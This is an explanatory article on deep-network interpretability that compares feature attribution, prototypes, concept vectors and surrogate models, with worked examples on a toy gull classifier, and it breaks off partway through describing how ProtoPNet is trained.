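# Prototypes, concept vectors and surrogate models as alternatives to feature attribution for explaining deep networks

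## Four kinds of explanation and the questions they answer

Deep neural networks read medical scans, sort photographs and help decide loan applications, but they contain too many adjustable numbers for anyone to follow their arithmetic by reading it. AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, already had about 62 million. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to describe what such networks do in terms a person can understand. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons for wanting these descriptions: engineers have to trace failures to their causes, European data protection law lets people contest certain automated decisions about them, and scientists may suspect that a network with unusually good predictions has picked up a regularity they do not yet know.

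Feature attribution, a popular family of methods, scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by its contribution to the output. Prototypes, concept vectors and surrogate models are alternatives that answer different questions.

### What a network computes

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights set during training, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations for that input. If a layer has 500 activations, they are the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. Every photograph therefore has a location in that space, and we can describe directions in it and distances between photographs. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a final function turns the logits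 into probabilities.

The gull network is an invented example with only three inputs. Each of them is 1 if the photograph has the property and 0 if it does not: x1 stands for a white head, x2 for grey wings and x3 for water in the background. The hidden layer (the layer between input and output) has two activations:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = x3

The logit for "gull" is

z = 3h1 + h2 − 1

and the answer is "gull" when z is positive. Take a white-headed, grey-winged bird photographed away from water, which is the input (1,1,0). Then h1 = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h2 = 0, so z = 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 and the answer is "gull". For the input (0,0,0) the sum inside the brackets is −1, which the maximum replaces with 0. Both activations are zero, z = −1, and the answer is "not gull". The usual conversion to a probability, the logistic function, turns these logits into about 88% and 27%. In the hidden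 layer's space, which is just a plane here, the two photographs sit at the points (1,0) and (0,0).

Real image classifiers take pixels as input and have no separate input for "white head", which is a large part of why they are hard to explain.

The gradient measures how fast an output changes as one of the numbers feeding into it changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a cat photograph in which raising the red value of a single pixel from 232 to 233 lowers the score for "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%. The gradient for that pixel is then roughly −0.1 percentage points per step. Repeating this for every pixel would take one run of the network per pixel, but software can compute all the gradients with one pass forward through the layers and one pass back. It can do the same for the activations of a hidden layer. In a linear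 model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every input (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*). In a deep network, it generally differs from one input to the next and describes only the effect of very small changes.

### The four questions

Suppose a network labels a photograph "zebra", and somebody wants to know why.

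Feature attribution addresses the question of which parts of the input mattered. It assigns a number to each pixel, word or table column. When the numbers are laid over the photograph as colours, they form a heat map (also called a saliency map), which might highlight the animal's flank. The plain gradient is the simplest such method; integrated gradients and Shapley values are more elaborate.

A prototype explanation shows which stored examples the input resembles. A prototype is a stored example or a piece of one, so here the explanation might be a few patches of striped hide from the training photographs, each with a similarity score. The main design of this type is the part-prototype network, which classifies an input by comparing its patches with learned prototype patches.

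Concept vectors are used to test which concepts a network's output depends on. A researcher collects pictures of striped things and of other things, then finds the direction in a layer's activation space that separates the two groups. This direction is called a concept activation vector (CAV). The TCAV method then calculates the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra logit.

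A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the network. It addresses the question of what simpler rule would give the same answers. The rule might be a short decision tree about stripes, legs and manes. Some surrogates, such as those LIME produces, imitate the network only near one input, and others imitate it everywhere.

*xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of methods for image recognition, also sorts explanations by the question they answer. It pairs heat maps with "Where does the model look?" and prototypes with "What case does this data resemble?" Other surveys draw the boundaries differently. Zhang and colleagues count a TCAV score as a form of attribution because it too assigns importance to something, and *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) allows the same broader use of the term. But a TCAV score applies to a concept that people supply,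 such as "striped", rather than to pixels already in the data, so somebody first has to establish that the network's activations contain anything corresponding to that concept.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explanations that produce their own outputs from those that don't. A tester can compare a surrogate's outputs with the network's. A list of attribution scores produces no outputs, so the tester has to add a procedure, such as deleting every low-scoring part of the input and running the network on what is left, and the result of the test depends partly on that procedure.

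Zhang and colleagues also rank explanations by how explicit they are, with logical rules at the top, then methods that find meaning in hidden layers, then attribution, then examples. They reason that a heat map is only a mask over a picture, so the viewer has to supply the explanation, such as "the network chose zebra because of the stripes". The marked region has a colour, a texture and a shape, and the heat map does not show which of these mattered. That seems right about heat maps, but the ranking is based on the form of explanations and does not establish which ones people use well.

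### One input or the whole network, post-hoc or built-in

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) separates local explanations, which concern one input, from global explanations, which concern the whole network, with explanations of a class or group of inputs in between. It draws the distinction using cases like the following. A doctor reading an X-ray wants the reasons for this patient's diagnosis, which is a local explanation. An ornithologist who uses a classifier in a nature reserve may care more about the features that the network associates with a species in general, which is an explanation of a class. Somebody who has to certify a system would like all of its decision rules, which is a global explanation.

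Mucsányi and colleagues observe that explanation methods mostly try to replace part of the network with a weighted sum, because people can understand a sum of a few terms. This is fairly easy for the entire network near one input, or for a few layers over all inputs, but they consider it impossible to do faithfully for the entire network over all inputs. A short global explanation of a deep network therefore leaves something out.

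Explanations also differ in whether they are added after training or built into the network. A post-hoc explanation takes a trained network and leaves it unchanged, while a built-in explanation is, by design, part of the network's own computation. Most kinds are usually one or the other, as the table indicates, but there are exceptions. For example, a concept bottleneck model is a built-in counterpart to the concept vector. It first predicts human-named concepts from the image, then predicts the class from those concepts alone.

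| Kind of explanation | Usual reach | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | One input | Post-hoc |
| Prototypes | One input, compared with a stock of examples that serves all inputs | Built-in |
| Concept vectors | One class | Post-hoc |
| Surrogate models | The neighbourhood of one input, or the whole network | Post-hoc |

A built-in explanation is not necessarily correct, even though the network uses it to compute its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. Their example is attention, a component of language networks that assigns a weight to each word. Some researchers had treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until others produced evidence that cast doubt on that reading.

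### Correct explanations and understandable ones

The literature uses its terms loosely, so four of them need fixed meanings. Subhash and colleagues found that papers sometimes use "robustness", "stability" and even "fidelity" for the same property. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) had to sort the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups before comparing them.

Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation reflects what the network computes. Comprehensibility is how well a person can understand and use the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other. The complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it. A sentence made up afterwards can be perfectly clear even if it doesn't reflect what the network computed. Jacovi and Goldberg add the term plausibility for how convincing an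 explanation is to people. They object to testing faithfulness by asking people to judge the explanation. People who could judge whether an explanation matches the network's reasoning would already understand the network and would not need the explanation.

Researchers measure faithfulness indirectly. In a deletion test, for example, they remove the features an explanation ranks highest and check how far the output falls. Faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree about the same method, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every test on every input, because an explanation simpler than the network loses information and must deviate from the network somewhere. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs.

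Fidelity is a narrower measure that is easier to compute. It is how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the network's on a stated set of inputs. For a classifier, it is usually the percentage of inputs on which the two give the same answer. High fidelity does not guarantee that the surrogate predicts real outcomes well. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate missed the small part of the network's behaviour that made the network more accurate than the linear model.

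Simulatability is how well a person can predict the network's output on new inputs. *ConSim* (2025) describes how experimenters measure it. Participants read a description of the task, study examples with the network's outputs and perhaps explanations, and then guess the outputs for new examples. The score is the share of correct guesses. In forward simulation, participants predict the output for an input, sometimes with its explanation in view. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and its explanation, and then predict the output after the input is edited. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) notes that forward simulation can be trivial because many explanations reveal the output. Some researchers now replace the human participants with language models, which is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can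 bypass the explanations.

Simulatability is closer to a test of use than a questionnaire is, but neither simulatability nor success at some other task is the same as faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the network is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions accompanied by highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the network had done.

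The danger in practice is an explanation that reads well but is wrong. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built one on purpose. They used data on about 32,000 American defendants released on bail, with 37 features for each, to predict who would flee or commit a new crime. They first asked 47 law students which features such a system should use. The students most often wanted to leave out race and gender and include previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a classifier that relied on race and gender and ignored the other two. Finally, they fitted a surrogate, a short set of if-then rules that had to avoid race and gender and was rewarded for mentioning jail terms and missed court dates. The surrogate agreed with the classifier on 98.2% of the defendants held back for testing.

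Of the students who saw the classifier's actual rules, 9.1% said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw only the surrogate, which didn't mention race or gender. A different surrogate, with 98.9% fidelity, did mention them, and only 10% of the students who saw it trusted the classifier, so the difference came from the features shown rather than from fidelity. The 41 participants were spread over four conditions, so each percentage is based on about ten people, but a gap between 9% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The participants had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

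The trick works because different features can carry the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this for the extreme case in which two columns of data always hold the same value. The classifier uses the second column and the surrogate uses the first, so they agree on every case. The surrogate therefore has perfect fidelity, even though it names a column that the classifier never uses. More data of the same kind would not expose the error. That would require changing one column while holding the other fixed, or asking about the suspect feature directly. When the researchers let six of their law students request rules broken down by race or gender, one of the six trusted the classifier.

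## How feature attribution works and what its scores leave out

The gradient, the simplest feature attribution, is also based on changing one input while holding the others fixed. In the gull network, the input (1,1,0) represents the white-headed, grey-winged bird photographed away from water. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 is positive there, so the maximum returns it unchanged, and a small increase in x1 or x2 raises the logit at a rate of 3. The rate for x3 is 1, so the gradient is (3, 3, 1).

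These scores don't explain well why the logit is 2. They add up to 7, and x3 gets a positive score even though the photograph contains no water. The gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters a lot. At (0,0,0) the sum inside the maximum is −1, and a small increase in either mark leaves it below zero, so the gradient is (0, 0, 1). Both marks get a score of zero, even though adding both would change the answer from "not gull" to "gull".

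In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the smaller example of a one-input network that computes f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output depends only on x. They propose that every method should satisfy a condition they call sensitivity: if an input differs from a reference input in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

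### Integrated gradients

Their own method, integrated gradients, gets past the flat stretches by using the gradient at many points instead of one. The user picks a baseline, a reference input meant to represent the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way. A feature's score is its average gradient multiplied by the amount by which the feature changed:

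IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

For the gull network, let the baseline be (0, 0, 0). The points on the line from there to (1, 1, 0) are (α, α, 0), so x1 + x2 − 1 equals 2α − 1. This is negative over the first half of the line, where the gradient for x1 is 0, and positive over the second half, where the gradient is 3. The average gradient is 1.5, and x1 changes by 1, so its score is 1.5. The score for x2 is also 1.5, by the same calculation. The score for x3 is 0 because x3 doesn't change.

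The scores (1.5, 1.5, 0) add up to 3, which is exactly the rise in the logit from −1 at the baseline to 2 at the photograph. Integrated gradients always have this property, called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using it to check the calculation. If the scores don't roughly add up to the change in output, the sum that approximates the integral needs more points.

The scores depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is (0,0,1), an empty stretch of water, its logit is 0 and the scores become (1.5, 1.5, −1), so the lack of water now counts against "gull". If it is (1,0,0), a white-headed bird without grey wings, the wings get all 3 points and the head gets none. None of these scores is wrong, because each set explains the difference between the photograph and a particular baseline, but heat maps rarely come with a note of which baseline was used.

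In photographs, the same arithmetic gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero even if the network recognises the bird by its black cap. Sundararajan and colleagues advise picking a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero, but they acknowledge that an image of random noise conveys the absence of objects just as well as a black one. For text, they replace the numbers that represent each word with zeros, which doesn't correspond to any possible sentence.

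### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Applied to a network, they treat the features as joining one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it joins, and its score is the average credit over all possible orders of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing attribution methods produce explanations of the same additive form, and proposed Shapley values, under the name SHAP, as the standard for all of them. The formula is

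φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that doesn't contain i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

The gull network's three features can be added in six orders. In three of them, x1 comes before x2 and adds nothing, because one mark alone leaves h1 at zero. In the other three, it comes after x2 and adds 3. Its average contribution is therefore 1.5, and by symmetry so is x2's. x3 is 0 in both the photograph and the baseline, so adding it never changes the output. The Shapley values are therefore also (1.5, 1.5, 0).

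Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores for the same prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which change from a baseline of (0,0) to (1,3). Integrated gradients follow the straight line between these points, where the first input is always the smaller one, so it gets the whole score of 1. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. They admit that preferring one of these results to the other is somewhat subjective.

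Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The formula uses the network's output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Even adding the pixels of a 100 by 100 image one at a time, in a single order, takes 10,000 runs of the network. Practical versions therefore sample some of the possible orders or, like Kernel SHAP, estimate the values by fitting a weighted linear model.

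A harder problem is how to define "absent", since a network needs a number for every input. In the gull example, absent features took the value 0. Lundberg and Lee instead define f(S) as the network's average output over the data, given the values of the features in S. This can give credit to a feature that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network computes z = 3x1 − 1, which depends only on the head, and half the birds in the data have both marks while the other half have neither. The average logit is 0.5, but among birds with grey wings it is 2, because these birds always have white heads too. The wings therefore get a credit of 1.5 if they are added before the head and 0 if they are added after it. Averaging over the two orders gives the wings 0.75, the same as the head.

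Lundberg and Lee's usual shortcut treats the features as independent, which would correctly give the wings a score of zero. But the shortcut involves running the network on white-headed birds without grey wings, which never occur in this collection.

The main argument for Shapley values and integrated gradients is that they follow from axioms. Lundberg and Lee list three properties: the scores must add up to the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the network changes so that the feature contributes more. They prove that only Shapley values have all three. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only method using a single path from baseline to input that always gives equal scores to features with interchangeable roles.

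These proofs are less decisive than they sound, since each singles out a different method as unique. Shapley values amount to an average over many paths, so the second proof doesn't cover them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that every such proof for integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

One of the axioms, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, however different they are inside. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends this requirement by arguing that scores could otherwise reflect details of the architecture. The requirement is reasonable for questions about inputs and outputs, but it means that nobody can use the scores to find out what a hidden layer computes.

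### Different networks with the same scores

The gull network classifies a bird as a gull only if it has both marks. An additive network computes z = 1.5x1 + 1.5x2 + x3 − 1, and an "either-mark" network computes z = 3 min(1, x1 + x2) + x3 − 1. With (0,0,0) as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values give all three networks the same scores for the same photograph.

| Network | Scores at (1,1,0) | Logit at (1,1,0) | Logit at (1,0,0) |
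|---|---|---|---|
| Gull network | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| Additive network | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Either-mark network | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Without the grey wings, the gull network answers "not gull", the additive network answers "gull" with less confidence, and the either-mark network answers "gull" as confidently as before. The scores do not show whether both marks are needed, whether each helps on its own, or whether one would have been enough. Predicting how a network will classify the next bird requires that information.

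The plain gradient does differ between the three networks at this photograph, with values of (3, 3, 1), (1.5, 1.5, 1) and (0, 0, 1). But most people would take the zeros for the either-mark network to mean that the marks are irrelevant, when the bird actually has more marks than that network needs.

Scoring every pair of features would capture some interactions, but a 100 by 100 image has about 50 million pairs of pixels, and some rules involve more than two features. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

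Attribution can also make a prediction look more certain than it is. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that most methods compute scores for one chosen class, so features that favour other classes rank low. They give the example of a hospital discharge summary with the phrase "denies chest pain". The full text might imply a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation for "readmitted" leaves out "denies" and highlights the rest, a reader might put the chance at 80%. Showing negative scores too would help, but people often look only at the top few features.

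The scores can still expose mistakes that nobody was looking for. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule got identical scores even though they had different neighbours. This led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. They could notice the problem without knowing how the features interacted.

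### Testing the scores

The best-known test is the deletion test. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure for images. The tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a neutral value, a few at a time, and records how quickly the class output falls. The insertion test does the reverse, restoring the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image.

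Interactions complicate this test too. In the gull network, deleting the first mark lowers the logit from 2 to −1, and deleting the second lowers it no further. In the either-mark network, the first deletion does nothing and the second causes the whole drop. The two marks play identical roles in each network, but the test makes one look decisive and the other useless, depending only on which is deleted first. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection for any function in which one of two active inputs is enough.

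The more serious flaw is that the altered images resemble nothing in the training data. Training on intact photographs does not determine how a network should respond to photographs peppered with grey dots. When the "gull" logit falls, the cause may be that the dots cover the bird's head, or that they form a texture the network associates with something else. The tester sees the same fall either way, so a method can earn a good result by choosing the pixels whose removal disturbs the network most. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no test they could think of could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or from the effects of altering the data.

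Gevaert and colleagues limit this problem by deleting at most 15% of the pixels. They also describe earlier work in which the results depended strongly on whether pixels were replaced with zeros or with noise. In their comparison on eight datasets, different tests appeared to measure different things, and the results on one dataset did not necessarily hold for another. A claim that a method "passes the deletion test" therefore means little without the dataset and the replacement value.

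In a retraining test, the tester deletes the top-ranked pixels from all the images, trains a new network on the results, and checks how much accuracy falls. The new network has been trained on images with gaps, but the scores were meant to explain the original network. If the original relied on the head and the wings are equally informative, the new network can use the wings and lose no accuracy, so a correct attribution to the head will look wrong.

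Jethani and colleagues describe another loophole. Suppose an attribution method always ranked the top left corner highest for gulls and the bottom right corner highest for other birds. A retrained network could then read the label from which corner was missing. They prefer to train a single judge network on images with random parts hidden, so that it learns to cope with missing parts without adapting to any particular method. This closes the loophole, but a judge that learns from the true labels measures how informative the features are, and the original network may use them differently.

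Randomisation checks avoid the problem of strange inputs by altering the network instead. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot be showing what the network has learned. The plain gradient maps changed substantially, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to produce a coarse map. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while it computes the gradient, produced almost the same maps throughout. These looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

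Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random. In the gull network, for example, replacing the weight 3 with a random −2 changes the scores at (1,1,0) from (1.5, 1.5, 0) to (−1, −1, 0). The marks still stand out from the background because x3 matches the baseline and so scores zero whatever the weights are. A heat map that showed only the size of the scores would look the same for both networks.

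Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images by memorising them, but learned no real connection between images and labels. Integrated gradients maps for handwritten digits still traced the digits, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

The 2021 follow-up *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed the checks on these images, so a method's failure may partly reflect the choice of images. Passing also does not show that a map is correct, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong features.

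A more direct test is to plant a feature whose importance is known. Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse and labeled them at random, so the birds carried no information about the label. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its hue. A network can only do well on this data by using the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy on test images. For these networks, nearly all the attribution should fall within the region where alterations could occur.

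None of the five methods tested came consistently close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of the attribution inside a region that covered an average of 40% of the image, so a random heat map would have scored 40%. The methods were generally better at attributing an answer to the presence of a watermark than to its absence, although a missing watermark was just as good a reason for a negative answer. This is strong evidence against using heat maps to search for unknown flaws in a dataset, because the maps matched the correct region only loosely even when the researchers knew what to look for.

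For text, Zhou and colleagues again assigned labels at random, this time to beer reviews, and then changed every article to "the" in reviews with a positive label and to "a" in reviews with a negative one. The networks were over 97% accurate. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weights, which some researchers had used as attribution scores. Networks designed to select a few words and classify the review from those alone selected almost only articles. But when only half of the articles in each review carried information, these networks sometimes selected the uninformative ones. The text networks were tiny compared with today's large language models, so the percentages don't apply to those models.

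### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several theorems suggest that better engineering won't remove all of these problems. Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023) prove in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that no attribution method can have these four properties at once: unused features score zero, the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores, the scores are complete, and the ranking of features stays the same for any two baselines with equal outputs.

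Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of features. For example, the function F = x1 − x2 equals 1 at the input (1, 0). Relative to the baseline (−1, −1), where F is 0, the first feature has risen by 2 and contributes 2, while the second has risen by 1 and contributes −1. Relative to the baseline (1, 1), where F is also 0, the first feature hasn't changed and contributes 0, while the second has fallen by 1 and contributes 1. The change of baseline therefore moves the scores from (2, −1) to (0, 1).

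The obvious response is to give up the fourth property and let the scores depend on the baseline. This is reasonable if attribution explains the difference between two inputs, as long as the user states the baseline. But then a question like "which feature matters most?" has no answer until someone specifies a baseline.

Jia and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion and recommend restricting the network's inputs in the first place. In a network that predicts pancreatic cancer, they cut the number of inputs from 5,427 to 83. The probability that the network ranks a random future patient above a random person without the disease fell only from 0.834 to 0.826. Doctors can read all 83 inputs, but the list doesn't show how the network combines them.

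A different conflict arises when features carry nearly the same information, like the duplicate columns in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two equally accurate models, one of which relies more on the first feature and the other on the second. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, so it can't also be stable, meaning the same for both. The conflict can be avoided only by leaving the two features unranked. The preprint includes a computer-checked proof, and the core argument is four lines long. It proposes averaging Shapley values over many models, which makes the ranking more stable, but the average describes the collection of models and may be wrong about the one in use.

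*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves the broadest result. It covers methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of the networks' scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify. If the class of possible networks is moderately rich, as it is for deep networks, someone who uses these scores to infer how the network behaves may do no better than random guessing.

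If an attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, its score for a feature does not show whether a small increase in that feature would raise the output. Suppose a network with one input outputs 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 1. Completeness requires the score to be 1, whether the output is rising, flat or falling at x = 1. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because a network can add up one-input functions like this one.

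The theorem shows that such failures can happen, but it doesn't estimate how often they happen in networks trained in practice. It doesn't apply to linear models, whose slope is the same everywhere, so dividing the score by the change in the feature gives the slope exactly. It also requires enough distance between the baseline and the input for the output to change direction between them. The plain gradient can still be used for its original purpose, which is to describe the effect of very small changes.

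Bilodeau and colleagues advise first deciding what one wants to know about the network, then running it repeatedly on inputs that bear on that question. For the gull network, a single run at (1,0,0) shows whether a white head is enough. With a real photograph, the test would require a convincing picture of the same bird without its grey wings, since a crude edit would give the network the kind of unfamiliar input that makes deletion tests unreliable.

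## How prototype explanations work

It is hard to fake a convincing picture of a gull without its grey wings, but the training data may contain a real bird with a white head and brown wings. Explanations by example use such photographs. The simplest method works with any trained network. It runs all the training photographs through the network, records the activations each one produces in one layer, and shows the user the few photographs whose activations are closest to those of the new input.

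The gull network's hidden layer maps the white-headed bird with brown wings, input (1,0,0), to the point (0,0). It maps a bird with neither mark to the same point. A search for the white-headed bird's nearest neighbours therefore returns birds with neither mark, at a distance of zero, which shows that a white head on its own does not change the hidden layer's output. The attribution scores (1.5, 1.5, 0) did not show this.

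Neighbours can also mislead, because distance counts all directions in a layer's space equally, but the layers that follow usually don't. The gull at (1,0) is as far from a gull on water, at (1,1), as from a bird with neither mark, at (0,0). The logits of these two neighbours are 3 and −1, so the network classifies the first as a gull and the second as something else. A user should therefore look at the network's output for each neighbour as well as its picture. A different layer may also give different neighbours.

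A small set of typical examples can show how a network represents an entire class. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) finds these examples by running k-means on the network's activations for each class's training images. K-means places a fixed number of centres among the activations so that each activation lies close to one of them. The method then displays the images whose activations are nearest to the centres.

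### Resemblance and influence

A training example can resemble the input without having affected the prediction. Influence, unlike resemblance, measures how much the output would change if the developers had left the example out of the training data.

Suppose a model predicts y = wx and has two training examples, one with x = 1 and y = 1, the other with x = 10 and y = 20. The least-squares fit is w = (1 × 1 + 10 × 20) / (1² + 10²) = 201/101, or about 1.99, so the prediction for a new input x = 1 is about 1.99. Refitting without the first example, which has the same x as the input, would change the prediction only to 2, while refitting without the second would change it to 1. The second example almost entirely determines the prediction, and the first has almost no influence despite being the most similar to the input.

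Measuring influence in this way takes one new round of training for every example. Influence functions estimate the result from derivatives instead. If L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, then leaving out the training example z changes the loss on a test input t by approximately

(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, the gradients ∇L are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The gradient for z gives the direction in which this example pulls the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns this into a shift in the weights, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it is steeply curved. The gradient for t converts that shift into an effect on the loss for the new input. Sorting the training examples by this number puts the most helpful ones at one end and the most harmful at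 the other.

The formula assumes that leaving out a single example shifts the weights only slightly. In the two-example model, it correctly estimates that removing the nearby example raises w by 0.01, but it also estimates a shift of 0.01 for the distant example, where the true shift is 0.99. A single example rarely has that much influence among thousands of others. For AlexNet's 62 million weights, H would have nearly four quadrillion entries, so practical versions of the formula have to approximate H. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which often isn't true for deep networks.

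Ranking training examples by their influence on a prediction can help a developer find a mislabelled photograph that caused a mistake. It may not give a user a similar case to compare with the input, because the most influential examples may look nothing like it.

### ProtoPNet: classification by comparison

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, point out that examples found after training play no part in the network's computation, so an explanation based on them may not be faithful. Their prototypical part network, ProtoPNet, compares inputs with prototypes as part of its computation. It was the first part-prototype network, and most later designs are modifications of it.

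Chen et al. (2019) trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Its convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of an image, turn each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. Each of the 49 positions corresponds to a patch of the photograph and has 128, 256 or 512 activations, depending on the version, so each patch is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The network also stores ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, as points in the same space.

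The next layer computes the distance d from every patch to every prototype and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and the score approaches zero as the distance grows. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how well the best patch matches but not where it is in the photograph. The logit for each species is a weighted sum of the resulting 2,000 scores, one per prototype.

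We can turn the gull network into a miniature ProtoPNet by keeping its hidden layer and replacing the sum 3h1 + h2 − 1 with two prototypes: (1, 0.2) for gulls and (0, 1) for other birds. The network treats the whole photograph as a single patch, so it doesn't need to take a maximum over patches. The white-headed, grey-winged bird away from water is at (1, 0). Its squared distance from the gull prototype is 0.04, so the similarity is log(1.04/0.0401) = 3.26. Its squared distance from the other prototype is 2, so that similarity is log(3/2.0001) = 0.41. With a weight of 1 for a class's own prototype and −0.5 for the other one, the gull logit is 3.26 − 0.5 × 0.41 = 3.05. The logit for "other bird" is 0.41 − 0.5 × 3.26 = −1.22, so the network classifies the bird as a gull.

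A full-sized explanation has the same form with more rows. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 6.499 between the bird's head and a stored woodpecker head, and 4.392 between its wing and a stored wing. Each row shows the patch of the photograph, the stored patch, the score and the weight, and adding up the rows gives the logit. The user can also look at the rows for a rival species. For example, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

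### Training and projection

Training has three stages, which developers can repeat in a cycle. During stage one, the weights of the last layer stay fixed at 1 between a species and its own prototypes and at −0.5 between a species and all other prototypes. The software adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together to minimise

cross-entropy + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

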